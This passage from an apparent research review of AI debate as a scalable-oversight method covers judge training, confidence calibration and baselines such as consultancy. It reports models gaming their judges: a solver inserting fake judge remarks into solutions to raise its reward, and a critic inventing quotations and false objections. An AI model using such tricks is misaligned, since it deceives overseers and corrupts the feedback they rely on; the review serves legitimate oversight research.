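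Next, the experimenters trained judges on the evidence that the agents chose. At each training step, the agents picked their best cells against the current judge, and the experimenters then updated the judge towards the true class. The table gives the accuracy of judges that also saw which class the agent had named. The ranges cover three scoring rules for the debate.

| Protocol | Handwritten digits | Altered clothing images |
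|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Debate, four turns | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Debate no longer had any meaningful advantage, and with four turns it was clearly worse. It seems to have helped earlier by protecting a judge that was easy to fool, and the opponent added little once the judge had learned to resist selected evidence.

If the same were true of language models, some of debate's advantage with untrained judges would disappear once experimenters trained the judges properly. There are good reasons to doubt that the result fully carries over. The agents in the image experiments could not explain anything, and an explanation can help a judge with work it can't do alone. Even random cells from these images usually pointed to the right class, whereas random lines from a story rarely answer a question about it. There were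 also only four cells, so giving two of them to an opponent who wanted to hide the named class put debate at a large disadvantage. Arnesen's judge, which had seen both protocols in training, was still 9 points better with debate. But it never trained on the consultants it faced in the test, so the decisive comparison for language models would retrain one judge on current debaters and another on current consultants.

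The image experiment also showed that a poor choice of training target can make training fail. The experimenters trained some judges to say whether the agent's named class was correct, instead of identifying the class themselves. The judges' training loss fell steadily, which normally means that training is working, but in ten of thirteen cases the agents ended up naming the true class about 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes. This probably happened because a judge that rejects every claim is nearly always right if the claims are nearly always false. The agent then gains nothing by naming the true class, so neither would score better by changing. A judge that has to identify the class doesn't have the option of rejecting every claim.

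### Answering from memory

A trained judge might improve by remembering answers or noticing how wrong answers tend to be worded, without learning to weigh arguments. Radhakrishnan's blind judge is a good test of this because it had the same chance to learn both shortcuts without seeing any arguments. Its accuracy on new questions did not improve, so neither shortcut can explain why the judge that saw arguments became more accurate.

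Even before this training, the blind judge was right 67% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. It may have recognised some of the texts, or some answers may have been easy to guess. Either way, the arguments added about 11 percentage points to the final accuracy of 77.7%, while a comparison with chance would suggest 28. Khan's naive judge scored 48% on a more strictly filtered set of questions, so strict filtering appears to help.

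A judge that had memorised the whole dataset would score close to 100%. None does, but judges may still have memorised part of it. Suppose a judge remembers 20% of the answers and, on the rest, scores 75% under debate and 65% under consultancy. Its measured accuracy is 80% under debate and 72% under consultancy, so the debate advantage shrinks from 10 points to 8. Partial memorisation can therefore inflate reported accuracy while hiding some of the advantage of debate.

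A judge's memory of benchmark answers may matter less when the aim is to rank debaters. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models each judged a tournament between the same four debaters. One judge, a Llama model contaminated by fine-tuning on benchmark questions, ranked the debaters in the same order as five of the other six. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, which could hardly tell the debaters apart. If every debater defends the correct answer equally often, a judge's memory helps them all equally and leaves the order unchanged, but it would still distort a measurement of the judge's accuracy.

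A judge can also disregard a debate without remembering anything, by adopting one side's conclusion. In the code experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the gpt-oss judge adopted its critic's conclusions. Training does not necessarily stop this. The image judges that saw the agent's named class learned to accept it almost every time, and did just as well when the experimenters hid which agent had revealed which cell. This can be a sensible policy as long as the judge still catches enough false claims to deter lying. But high accuracy after training doesn't prove that the judge weighs one side's evidence against the other's. An experimenter can check by swapping the labels on the debaters' speeches, or by removing one side's replies, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

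### Debaters that exploit the judge

When debaters train for long enough against a fixed judge, they may learn what fools it. In a 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained without a critic began to insert comments into its solutions that posed as the judge's own remarks. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

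Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic also had to keep learning, because in preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than none.

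Adding an opponent does not fully protect the judge, because the opponent can exploit the judge too. Against a weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's work and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems and found that solvers became more accurate but critics won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the experimenter restricts them. Carro and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in October 2026.

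To check whether training had taught the debaters only tricks that worked on one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the same debates to a different judge, GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The debaters' gains carried over. Across versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Trained consultants quoted 70% less than at the start of training (though this figure varied a lot), and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated material from their first.

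This test is easy to include in any training experiment, but both judges were OpenAI models of the same generation and may share weaknesses. A trick that fools both would raise the correlation. The debater was also a small model trained for two iterations, so it put much less pressure on its judge than Kenton's solver did. A judge from another developer, or a sample of human verdicts, would make the test more demanding.

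Retraining the judge on current debates addresses the problem more directly, but it requires questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. To get around this, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and training the debaters on a new task whose answers only the experimenter knows. If the judge's verdicts became reliable on the new task as the debaters improved, its skill would have carried over. The 2023 update did not test this because there were too few suitable tasks.

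Kenton's experiments suggest that improving the judge would be worthwhile. The critic model learned to classify solutions accurately when the team used correct answers to train it as a judge, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for persuading the usual fixed judge of the true verdict. The team suspects that the fixed judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy. Training the judge might reduce either problem.

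### Mistakes in human labels

Arnesen's judge learned partly from wrong verdicts, but it does not have to inherit all the errors. Suppose people choose the wrong answer in 10% of debates, at random. When the transcript makes A certain to be right, the human verdict is still A only 90% of the time, so a perfectly trained judge puts 90% on A. When A has a 70% chance of being right, the verdict is A with probability

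0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

In both cases the judge still favours the right side. Random mistakes in the labels make it less confident and mean it needs more examples to learn, but it can end up more accurate than the people who supplied the labels.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If people choose the wrong answer in 60% of debates where that answer fits a popular belief, a model judge trained on their choices scores best by choosing it too, and more examples reinforce the mistake. The science-fiction stories probably limited this problem, but labels from debates on real-world topics like those in Carro's study, where many judges started with a false belief, would be poor training data.

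Gold labels avoid these errors wherever the official answers are right. They are better for training an accurate judge, while human verdicts are better for training a model to stand in for people. After its 2024 study, Kenton's group at Google DeepMind was training model judges to be better proxies for human judges, mainly because experiments run faster with models. The group still expected people to judge when developers used debate to align a real system, and wanted much more evidence before letting models replace human judges. Its 2026 training study used a standard Gemini model as the judge, with no fine-tuning on debates.

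To be a useful substitute for human judges, a model has to be wrong on the same debates as they are. A model that is more accurate than people would make debate look more effective than it would be with human judges. Even if a person and a model are each right 88% of the time, they give the same verdict on only 79% of questions when their mistakes are unrelated. Debaters trained against such a model would learn to exploit errors that people don't make. Checking whether a model makes the same mistakes as people requires several human verdicts on each test debate, because a single wrong verdict may be an accident that the same person would not repeat.

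## Measurements of judges' confidence

A verdict is more useful if the judge also indicates how likely it is to be wrong. An overseer can then act on the verdicts that are probably right and send the doubtful ones to another judge. Michael and colleagues also hope that confidence reports will let debate fail gracefully. On some questions, the best arguments for both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow, and a judge who then reports 50% confidence does less harm than one who is confidently wrong.

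### Ways of asking for confidence

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for the probability of each answer. Khan and colleagues did the same but accepted only values between 5% and 95%. On that scale, a judge who is right 99% of the time when certain will look underconfident, because they can report at most 95%.

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. had judges pick an answer and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In Carro et al., 0 meant "not at all confident" and 100 meant "extremely confident". Such a rating can be mistaken for a probability. With only two answers, judges should never think their own choice is less than 50% likely to be right, since they could switch to the other. But a judge who is guessing may sensibly enter 10, which an experimenter who reads it as a probability would take to mean that the judge was 90% sure of being wrong.

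Liu and colleagues used a coarser scale, with 6 and 7 as the highest ratings. A rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so researchers can use such a scale to test whether more confident judges are right more often, but not whether judges are overconfident.

An experimenter can measure a model judge's confidence without asking for it, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. Khan and colleagues took GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities for the letters A and B and scaled them to add up to 100%. If the model gives 72% to A, 8% to B and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in A is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. The prompt asked for the letter alone. If a model reasons in writing first, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning and will probably be close to 100%, even if a second attempt would have led to the other answer.

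The experimenter can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but a line in the prompt can change that number a great deal. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked ten models for their chances of winning a debate before they had seen any opposing argument. They claimed 73% on average against other models and about 64% against copies of themselves, where 50% is the only sensible answer. When the prompt told them that the chance was 50%, their average was exactly 50%. These models were debaters rather than judges, and they may have just repeated the figure in the prompt. The result is still a reason to be wary of using a model's written confidence to measure what it would get right.

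### Three measures on ten verdicts

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 20 points |
| 95% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 28 points |

The Brier score is the judge's average penalty under the quadratic rule (the squared distance between confidence and outcome), so lower is better. A right verdict at 60% adds 0.4², or 0.16, and a wrong one adds 0.6², or 0.36. The four verdicts at 60%, two right and two wrong, add 1.04. The three at 80%, all right, add 0.12. The three at 95% add 0.91, nearly all of it from the single mistake. Dividing the total of 2.07 by the ten verdicts gives a Brier score of 0.207. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25.

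Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts at each confidence level. Here it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 28.3, or 18.5 points, which researchers usually write as 0.185. With real data, they first sort the verdicts into confidence bands, such as 80% to 90%.

The experimenter can also discard verdicts below a confidence threshold and measure accuracy on the rest. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence leaves six of the ten, five of them right, which raises accuracy from 70% to 83%. A threshold of 90% leaves three verdicts and lowers accuracy to 67%, because this judge is right less often at 95% confidence than at 80%.

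These measures can rank judges differently. Another judge who gets seven of the ten right and reports 70% every time has a perfect ECE of zero. But the Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first judge's, and no confidence threshold can separate the correct verdicts from the wrong ones. ECE doesn't detect this problem because it only measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average.

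ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated judge won't be right on exactly 80% of a handful of verdicts given with 80% confidence. If such a judge's verdicts fell evenly into five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07 with 96 verdicts and 0.06 with 154.

### People judging debates about stories

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) of judges' final verdicts was 0.17 in human consultancies and 0.11 in human debates. The difference in sample size would explain only 0.01 or 0.02 of that gap, though the published table gives no margin of error for either figure. With GPT-4 as the adviser, the ECE was nearly the same for consultancy (0.17) and debate (0.16).

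The team plotted the probabilities that judges gave on every turn. In all four conditions, judges who reported 90% or more were overconfident. Those who reported less than 90% tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. When judges ended a human debate at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all human debates.

By contrast, judges in the later study, by Khan and colleagues, were underconfident. The two results conflict only partly, because both studies found underconfidence when judges were moderately confident, and the overconfidence in the earlier study came from the top of the scale, which the later study mostly excluded by limiting confidence to 95%. That limit may have stopped some judges from claiming near-certainty on wrong answers. Judges in the later study had also practised on a calibration game, and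 they read debates by a model rather than by people.

Debate produced better Brier scores than consultancy in that study, and the scores varied less from judge to judge. The calibration results were similar when the team pooled all 3,315 verdicts from the trial batches and the main test.

### Discarding uncertain verdicts

Khan and colleagues found that judges in static debates were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and that 94% of those verdicts were right. At every confidence threshold, the verdicts that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

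Overall accuracy in debate was 88%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Discarding them removes roughly two thirds of the mistakes, but throws out more than three correct verdicts for each wrong one. This is worthwhile if someone can review the discarded questions, or if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. An experimenter who quotes the 94% accuracy should always add that it covers only 65% of the verdicts, because almost any protocol can reach high accuracy on its easiest questions.

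Carro and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with people judging claims about science and technology. Accuracy after a debate was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts, about 60, met the highest threshold, so the 75.0% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Highly confident verdicts from the story judges were 94% accurate and made up more than twice as large a share of their total.

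Confidence can also be used to weight judges' votes in a group, without excluding any judge. In the same study, a simple majority of the human judges was right after debate in 45 of 72 groups (62.5%), and a confidence-weighted vote was right in 47 (65.3%). Weighting also added two correct groups when the team pooled the judges' opinions from before the debate. The debate itself improved the groups' accuracy much more than weighting did.

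In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, accuracy didn't differ meaningfully between more and less confident judges. Of the 369 judges, 297 read debates in which one side used a rhetorical trick. Of these, 86 rated their confidence at 6 or 7, and fewer than half of those 86 were right. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of siding with the debater who used the trick, though the evidence for this trend is weak (95% confidence interval 0% to 42%).

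The tricks don't seem to have made judges surer overall, since 29% gave one of the top two ratings both with and without them. But they may have changed which judges were sure. A judge who misses the evidence on a story question has reason to feel unsure, so a confidence threshold will catch many such verdicts, but a judge whom a debater has misled has no such reason.

The team's selection method made these debates harder than most, but a debater trained to win would also search for arguments that persuade the judge. A threshold chosen on ordinary debates may therefore fail once debaters have learned to lead the judge into confident mistakes.

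### Overconfident models

Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had read. It was overconfident under every protocol. When its less confident verdicts were discarded, it was still more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every threshold, but its accuracy was disappointing even when very few verdicts remained, especially in consultancy. The model was better calibrated in interactive debates than in static ones. The team suspects this is because it could read the human judge's messages. If so, the better calibration is partly due to the human judge.

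The clearest sign of the problem came from the debates in which swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict. Its confidence there ought to have been near 50%, but in 25% of these cases it was over 98%. (The team's wording, "25% of the total cases", could also mean a quarter of all debates, though a quarter of the reversals seems more likely.)

An experimenter can correct for the effect of order by averaging the judge's probabilities from the two runs. If a judge gives A a probability of 98% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50%, and the verdict will be discarded under a confidence threshold. Averaging does not correct a judge that is confidently wrong in both orders.

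The team expected GPT-4's base model, the version before training as an assistant, to give better calibrated probabilities, but its position bias was so strong that it always chose A.

These results are from early 2024, and newer models may be better calibrated. But a measurement by Carro and colleagues suggests that stated confidence can still be nearly useless to an overseer. They put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels of three and gave each copy a true or false general belief about the topic. After the debate, outnumbered judges reported an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100 if they had the true belief and 78.7 if they had the false one. However, being told what to believe may have made the judges with false beliefs unusually sure.

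### The COVID-19 study

Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence before and after each session, so their study shows how debate and consultancy changed it. They took claims about COVID-19 from a dataset whose labels are based on expert checks against scientific articles. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed claims that were vague, out of date or easy to guess from their wording, leaving 121 claims. Each judge received up to 15 claims related to their answers in the recruitment survey.

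A session went as follows:

1. The judge called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant with an assigned side. The judge wrote a question or comment of at least 50 characters in each round.
3. The judge gave a final verdict and confidence rating and explained the decision in writing.

The advisers could cite web pages that the team had collected for each claim. Some of the pages contained misinformation, so the side defending the wrong answer also had sources to quote. Judges couldn't read the pages themselves.

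Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy did badly because judges were right in only 37% of sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with about 84% where the consultant argued for the correct one. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued against them, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

The Brier scores went in opposite directions. The last column below gives a(1 − a), the score of an imaginary judge who has the same accuracy a and always reports confidence a.

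| Human judges | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved the score by 0.041. The imaginary judge would gain 0.023 of this from the higher accuracy alone, so about 0.018 came from confidence that fitted the verdicts better. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069, and lower accuracy explains only 0.003 of that. Consultancy mainly made people more confident without making them right more often. Among judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate.

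The scores after debate are still poor. Judges would have scored better by reporting 70% on every claim after debate and 50% on every claim after consultancy. The rating scale may partly explain this, if some judges entered low numbers to mean that they were guessing.

Differences in the judges' practice and selection also weaken the comparison between protocols. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them for debates, partly for thoughtful engagement and well-argued explanations. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy and Brier scores before the debates were close to those before the consultancies, so they had not started with much better knowledge. But careful judges may gain more from hearing arguments, which would make debate look better than it is.

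Debate helped most when judges were initially unsure. Its advantage over consultancy was 20 points for judges whose initial confidence was below 40, 10 points for those between 40 and 70, and 7 points for those above 70. Carro and colleagues found a similar tendency, with gains from debate about 4 points larger among less confident judges, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Model judges with human personas

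Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same claims in the role of a particular participant. The prompt included that person's age, gender, education, politics and other background details, along with their survey answers about masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
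| Qwen-2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Debaters who knew the judge's beliefs could have used them to mislead the judge, but accuracy didn't fall. The team concludes that persona judges may be useful overseers. It is less clear why a persona helps, since a description of someone's politics contains no information about viruses. A persona might make the model read the arguments more critically, or the wording of the longer prompt might have an effect.

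In debates, a persona also didn't make GPT-4o a better substitute for the human judge. The two agreed on 67.9% of claims without a persona and 66.1% with one. If their mistakes were unrelated, their accuracies would lead them to agree on about 58% and 61% of claims, so the extra agreement, which reflects shared mistakes, fell from 10 points to 5. In consultancy, however, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

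The Brier scores in this study come only from human judges. In consultancy, at least, model judges given the standard prompt were asked for a verdict of true or false with no confidence, so the persona judges' calibration cannot be inferred from their accuracy.

### Debate, training and rescaling

Several things could improve a judge's calibration, and the evidence for each is different.

Debate itself has the most support as a way to improve judges' calibration. Human judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy in all three studies that compared the two, although in the study by Michael and colleagues the advantage nearly vanished when GPT-4 was the adviser. The best evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, because the same judges worked under every protocol throughout. In the other two studies, judges had unequal practice with the two protocols.

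GPT-4-Turbo became better calibrated on new transcripts after Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts. The evidence that training improves people's calibration is only suggestive. Judges in the two story-based studies played the calibration game or saw the graph of their possible scores, but neither study had an untrained group for comparison.

Rescaling corrects a judge's reported confidence without changing the judge. The experimenter collects verdicts on questions with known answers, measures how often the judge is right at each level of confidence, and replaces future reports with those measured rates. If judges who report 95% are right 88% of the time, a report of 95% becomes 88%. Under the logarithmic rule, this raises the expected score from −0.58 to −0.53, a gain about equal to the penalty for one more round. If judges who report 99% were also right 88% of the time,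 the same correction would gain 0.28.

Debate researchers have adjusted confidences in similar ways, but to combine judges' votes. Khan and colleagues squared their judges' confidences before adding up votes, and Carro and colleagues used recalibrated confidences to weight the votes of model judges. With seven judges, the weighted vote was right 62% of the time after debate, compared with 56% for a simple majority. Both teams measured whether the group chose the right answer, which doesn't show whether the adjusted confidences matched the judges' accuracy. A direct test would compare Brier scores before and after rescaling on debates not used to fit the correction.

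Such a test should cover the limits of rescaling. If the correction leaves verdicts in the same order of confidence, keeping the most confident 65% will select the same verdicts as before, with the same accuracy. The correction also needs plenty of data. Fitted to the ten invented verdicts above, it would turn every future report of 80% into certainty because of three lucky answers. It is also reliable only if new debates resemble the old ones, so an experimenter who trains the debaters further would have to collect new verdicts on questions with known answers and fit the correction again.

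## How judge choices change the measured advantage of debate

Most of the judge-side changes described so far can also make judges more accurate in consultancy, so better judging does not necessarily increase the advantage of debate. The table lists the studies that measured accuracy in both protocols with the same kind of judge. It leaves out the code and puzzle experiments of Elasky and colleagues, who reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

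| Study | Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points | Consultancy began months after debate |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points | Advisers were poor at deceiving; judges had coaching on AI advisers |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points | Same judges in both protocols; three fixed rounds |
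| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Language models | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Judges believed most consultants |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People | 70% | 60% | 10 points | Everyone did consultancy first; only some went on to debate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 77% | 68% | 9 points | Nobody questioned the consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 58% | 49% | 9 points | No hidden text; different people in each protocol |
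| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% | 2 points | No hidden text; judge knew most answers beforehand |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, told what to believe | 51% | 48% | 3 points | Half the judges received a false belief |

Subtracting one row's advantage from another's doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the rows differ in many other ways. Only the two rows from Khan and colleagues come close to doing so, because they used the same advisers with different judges.

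A change to the judge can affect accuracy in debate and consultancy equally or very unequally. If a judge scores 80% in debate and 70% in consultancy, and closer reading adds 3 points to each, debate's advantage is still 10 points. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues tried majority voting, the advantage grew by up to 4.5 points, because accuracy rose by about 4 points in debate and fell by up to 0.5 points in consultancy. Reporting only the advantage would hide the drop in consultancy accuracy.

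### One adviser or two

Some of debate's lead over consultancy comes simply from hearing a case for each answer, whether or not the advisers respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues measured this by adding two stronger baselines to ordinary consultancy, which they call single consultancy:

- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenter averages the resulting probabilities.
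- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

Averaging helps a judge that believes too readily, because its excessive trust in each consultant cancels out, leaving the difference between their two cases. Suppose the judge gives 80% to answer A after hearing A's consultant, and 70% to answer B after hearing B's. One of these verdicts must be wrong. But 70% for B means 30% for A, so the average for A is 55%, which gives a single verdict for A.

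The table sets these baselines beside the earlier results for questions that the debater model found easy and hard.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate has a 9-point advantage over single consultancy. Hearing both sides separately accounts for 4 of those points, and reading them together accounts for another 3. That leaves only 2 points for everything that distinguishes debate from two consultants who don't respond to each other.

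Even those 2 points may not come from rebuttals. The debaters had trained to win debates, whereas the speeches in all three consultancies came from a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The team found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts, and the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, where debaters could not answer each other, as after two-turn debates. The gap between debate and double consultancy is wider on hard questions (3.7 points) than on easy ones (0.3), but the difference in training could also explain this.

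The fair baseline depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Single consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who sees one persuasive answer. But raters in RLHF often compare two outputs, and double consultancy is closer to that setup. Double consultancy is also the better baseline for testing whether an opponent's reply helps.

Double consultancy could still fall behind debate as models train for longer. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill but showed no such trend with the consultants' skill under any of the three baselines. A 2-point advantage measured now may therefore understate debate's advantage after much more training.

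### How often the adviser is right

Kenton and colleagues changed the baseline by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. They call this open consultancy, following a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger. They did this by keeping only the existing sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it gave when asked the question directly. The consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images.

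With assigned answers, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy the same judge scores 88%, 84% or 71%, without examining a single argument. More generally, if the consultant is right on a share r of questions, and the judge believes a share h of correct consultants and a share d of wrong ones, accuracy is

rh + (1 − r)(1 − d).

Suppose a judge believes consultants 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. In debate, the same judge finds the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer the model would have chosen.

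| Consultant is right | Consultancy | Debate | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| 71% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 84% | 79% | 80% | 1 point |
| 88% | 82% | 80% | −2 points |

The judge is equally gullible in every row. Debate loses its advantage only because a gullible judge makes fewer mistakes when the adviser is usually right.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen and the other opposes it. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy on questions about a text hidden from the judge. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in consultancy.

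Debate's advantage appears when the results are split by whether the model chose correctly. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe a wrong choice as a correct one. In debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected slightly more correct ones. A developer who trained a model on the consultancy verdicts would reward its mistakes almost as reliably as its correct answers, and consultancy's higher overall accuracy would do little to make up for that.

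With human judges, the measured advantage of debate depends on the mix of honest and dishonest consultants. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were 84% accurate with honest consultants, 37% with dishonest ones and 70% in debate. If these accuracies stayed the same, consultancy would match debate once about 70% of consultants were honest. The same calculation gives about 86% for the human advisers of Michael and colleagues, assuming that half of the consultants in that study were honest.

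In practice, the rates would probably change. People who know an adviser is usually right have reason to trust it more, and the questions a good adviser gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. Kenton and colleagues suspect this explains why judges caught fewer wrong consultants in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy.

Assigning models an answer to defend makes deception common enough to study, but it exaggerates how often a current model would argue for something false. When models choose their own answers, their mistakes are mostly sincere because developers have already trained them to be honest, so the test provides little evidence about a model that chooses a wrong answer on purpose.

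In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments designed around debate don't generalise to other protocols. They propose measuring how much better an adviser scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. In a simple version, where an adviser scores 1 for persuading the judge and 0 otherwise, the COVID-19 consultants would average 0.84 when arguing for the truth and 0.63 when arguing for a falsehood, a difference of 0.21. Debaters would average 0.70 and 0.30, a difference of 0.40. The share of honest advisers doesn't affect these differences, provided the judge's behaviour stays the same.

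If a model is usually right, experimenters should also compare debate with accepting the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that the model was right most of the time. Neither of its two studies found an overall advantage for the simple protocols it tried. In one, showing people arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched the question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was incorrect. Someone who starts out believing the model may look for evidence that it is right, so letting people investigate doesn't guarantee a stronger check. A debate experiment with assigned answers and judges who have no initial opinion avoids this problem, but a real overseer would face it.

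### Stronger and weaker judges

More capable judges are generally more accurate in debate, but they are also more accurate when there is no opposing debater. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were more accurate than model judges both with and without an opposing debater, but their debate advantage was smaller. Among the models, GPT-4-Turbo judged long debates better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

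Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy both with and without a hidden text, but comparing debate with no adviser at all gave less encouraging results. On text questions where the judge could see everything, four judges showed three different patterns:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
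| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The team thinks Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so they were no more capable than the judge. Debate may therefore help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments. Four judges from 2024 are too few to establish the limits of that range.

A judge can also fail to use a good argument. The team read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged and attributed 11 of the mistakes to the judge's logical errors. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. Better debaters would have helped this judge little and might have been unnecessary for a judge with better logic.

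Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared a wider range of models as both judges and debaters. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles using Elo, the rating system from chess. The judge's probability of beating a debater is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400)).

A judge wins 50% of the time against an equally rated opponent and 64% of the time against one rated 100 points lower. The team then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

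On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, more capable models were better judges but no better at beating the judge as debaters. The researchers consider the debaters' lack of improvement natural because the two debaters work against each other. They found similar patterns on the QuALITY stories and logic puzzles, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance in either role barely changed with capability.

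The result is encouraging for debate because it suggests that judges can improve without debaters becoming equally better at misleading them. But it is weak evidence about the debate advantage, because Engels and colleagues did not test consultancy, so there is no consultancy result to subtract from the debate result. On TruthfulQA, the judge also sees everything the debaters see, and a more capable judge may do better because it already knows the answer.

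Studies also disagree about how much debater skill affects judge accuracy. Accuracy rose by 4 points when Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on stories. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller rise with stronger debaters on tasks with a hidden text, and little change on other tasks. The flat line on TruthfulQA fits Kenton and colleagues' result, but the flat line on QuALITY is harder to reconcile with the other studies.

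### Judges who begin with an opinion

For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image biological molecules. No outside expert checked the statements.

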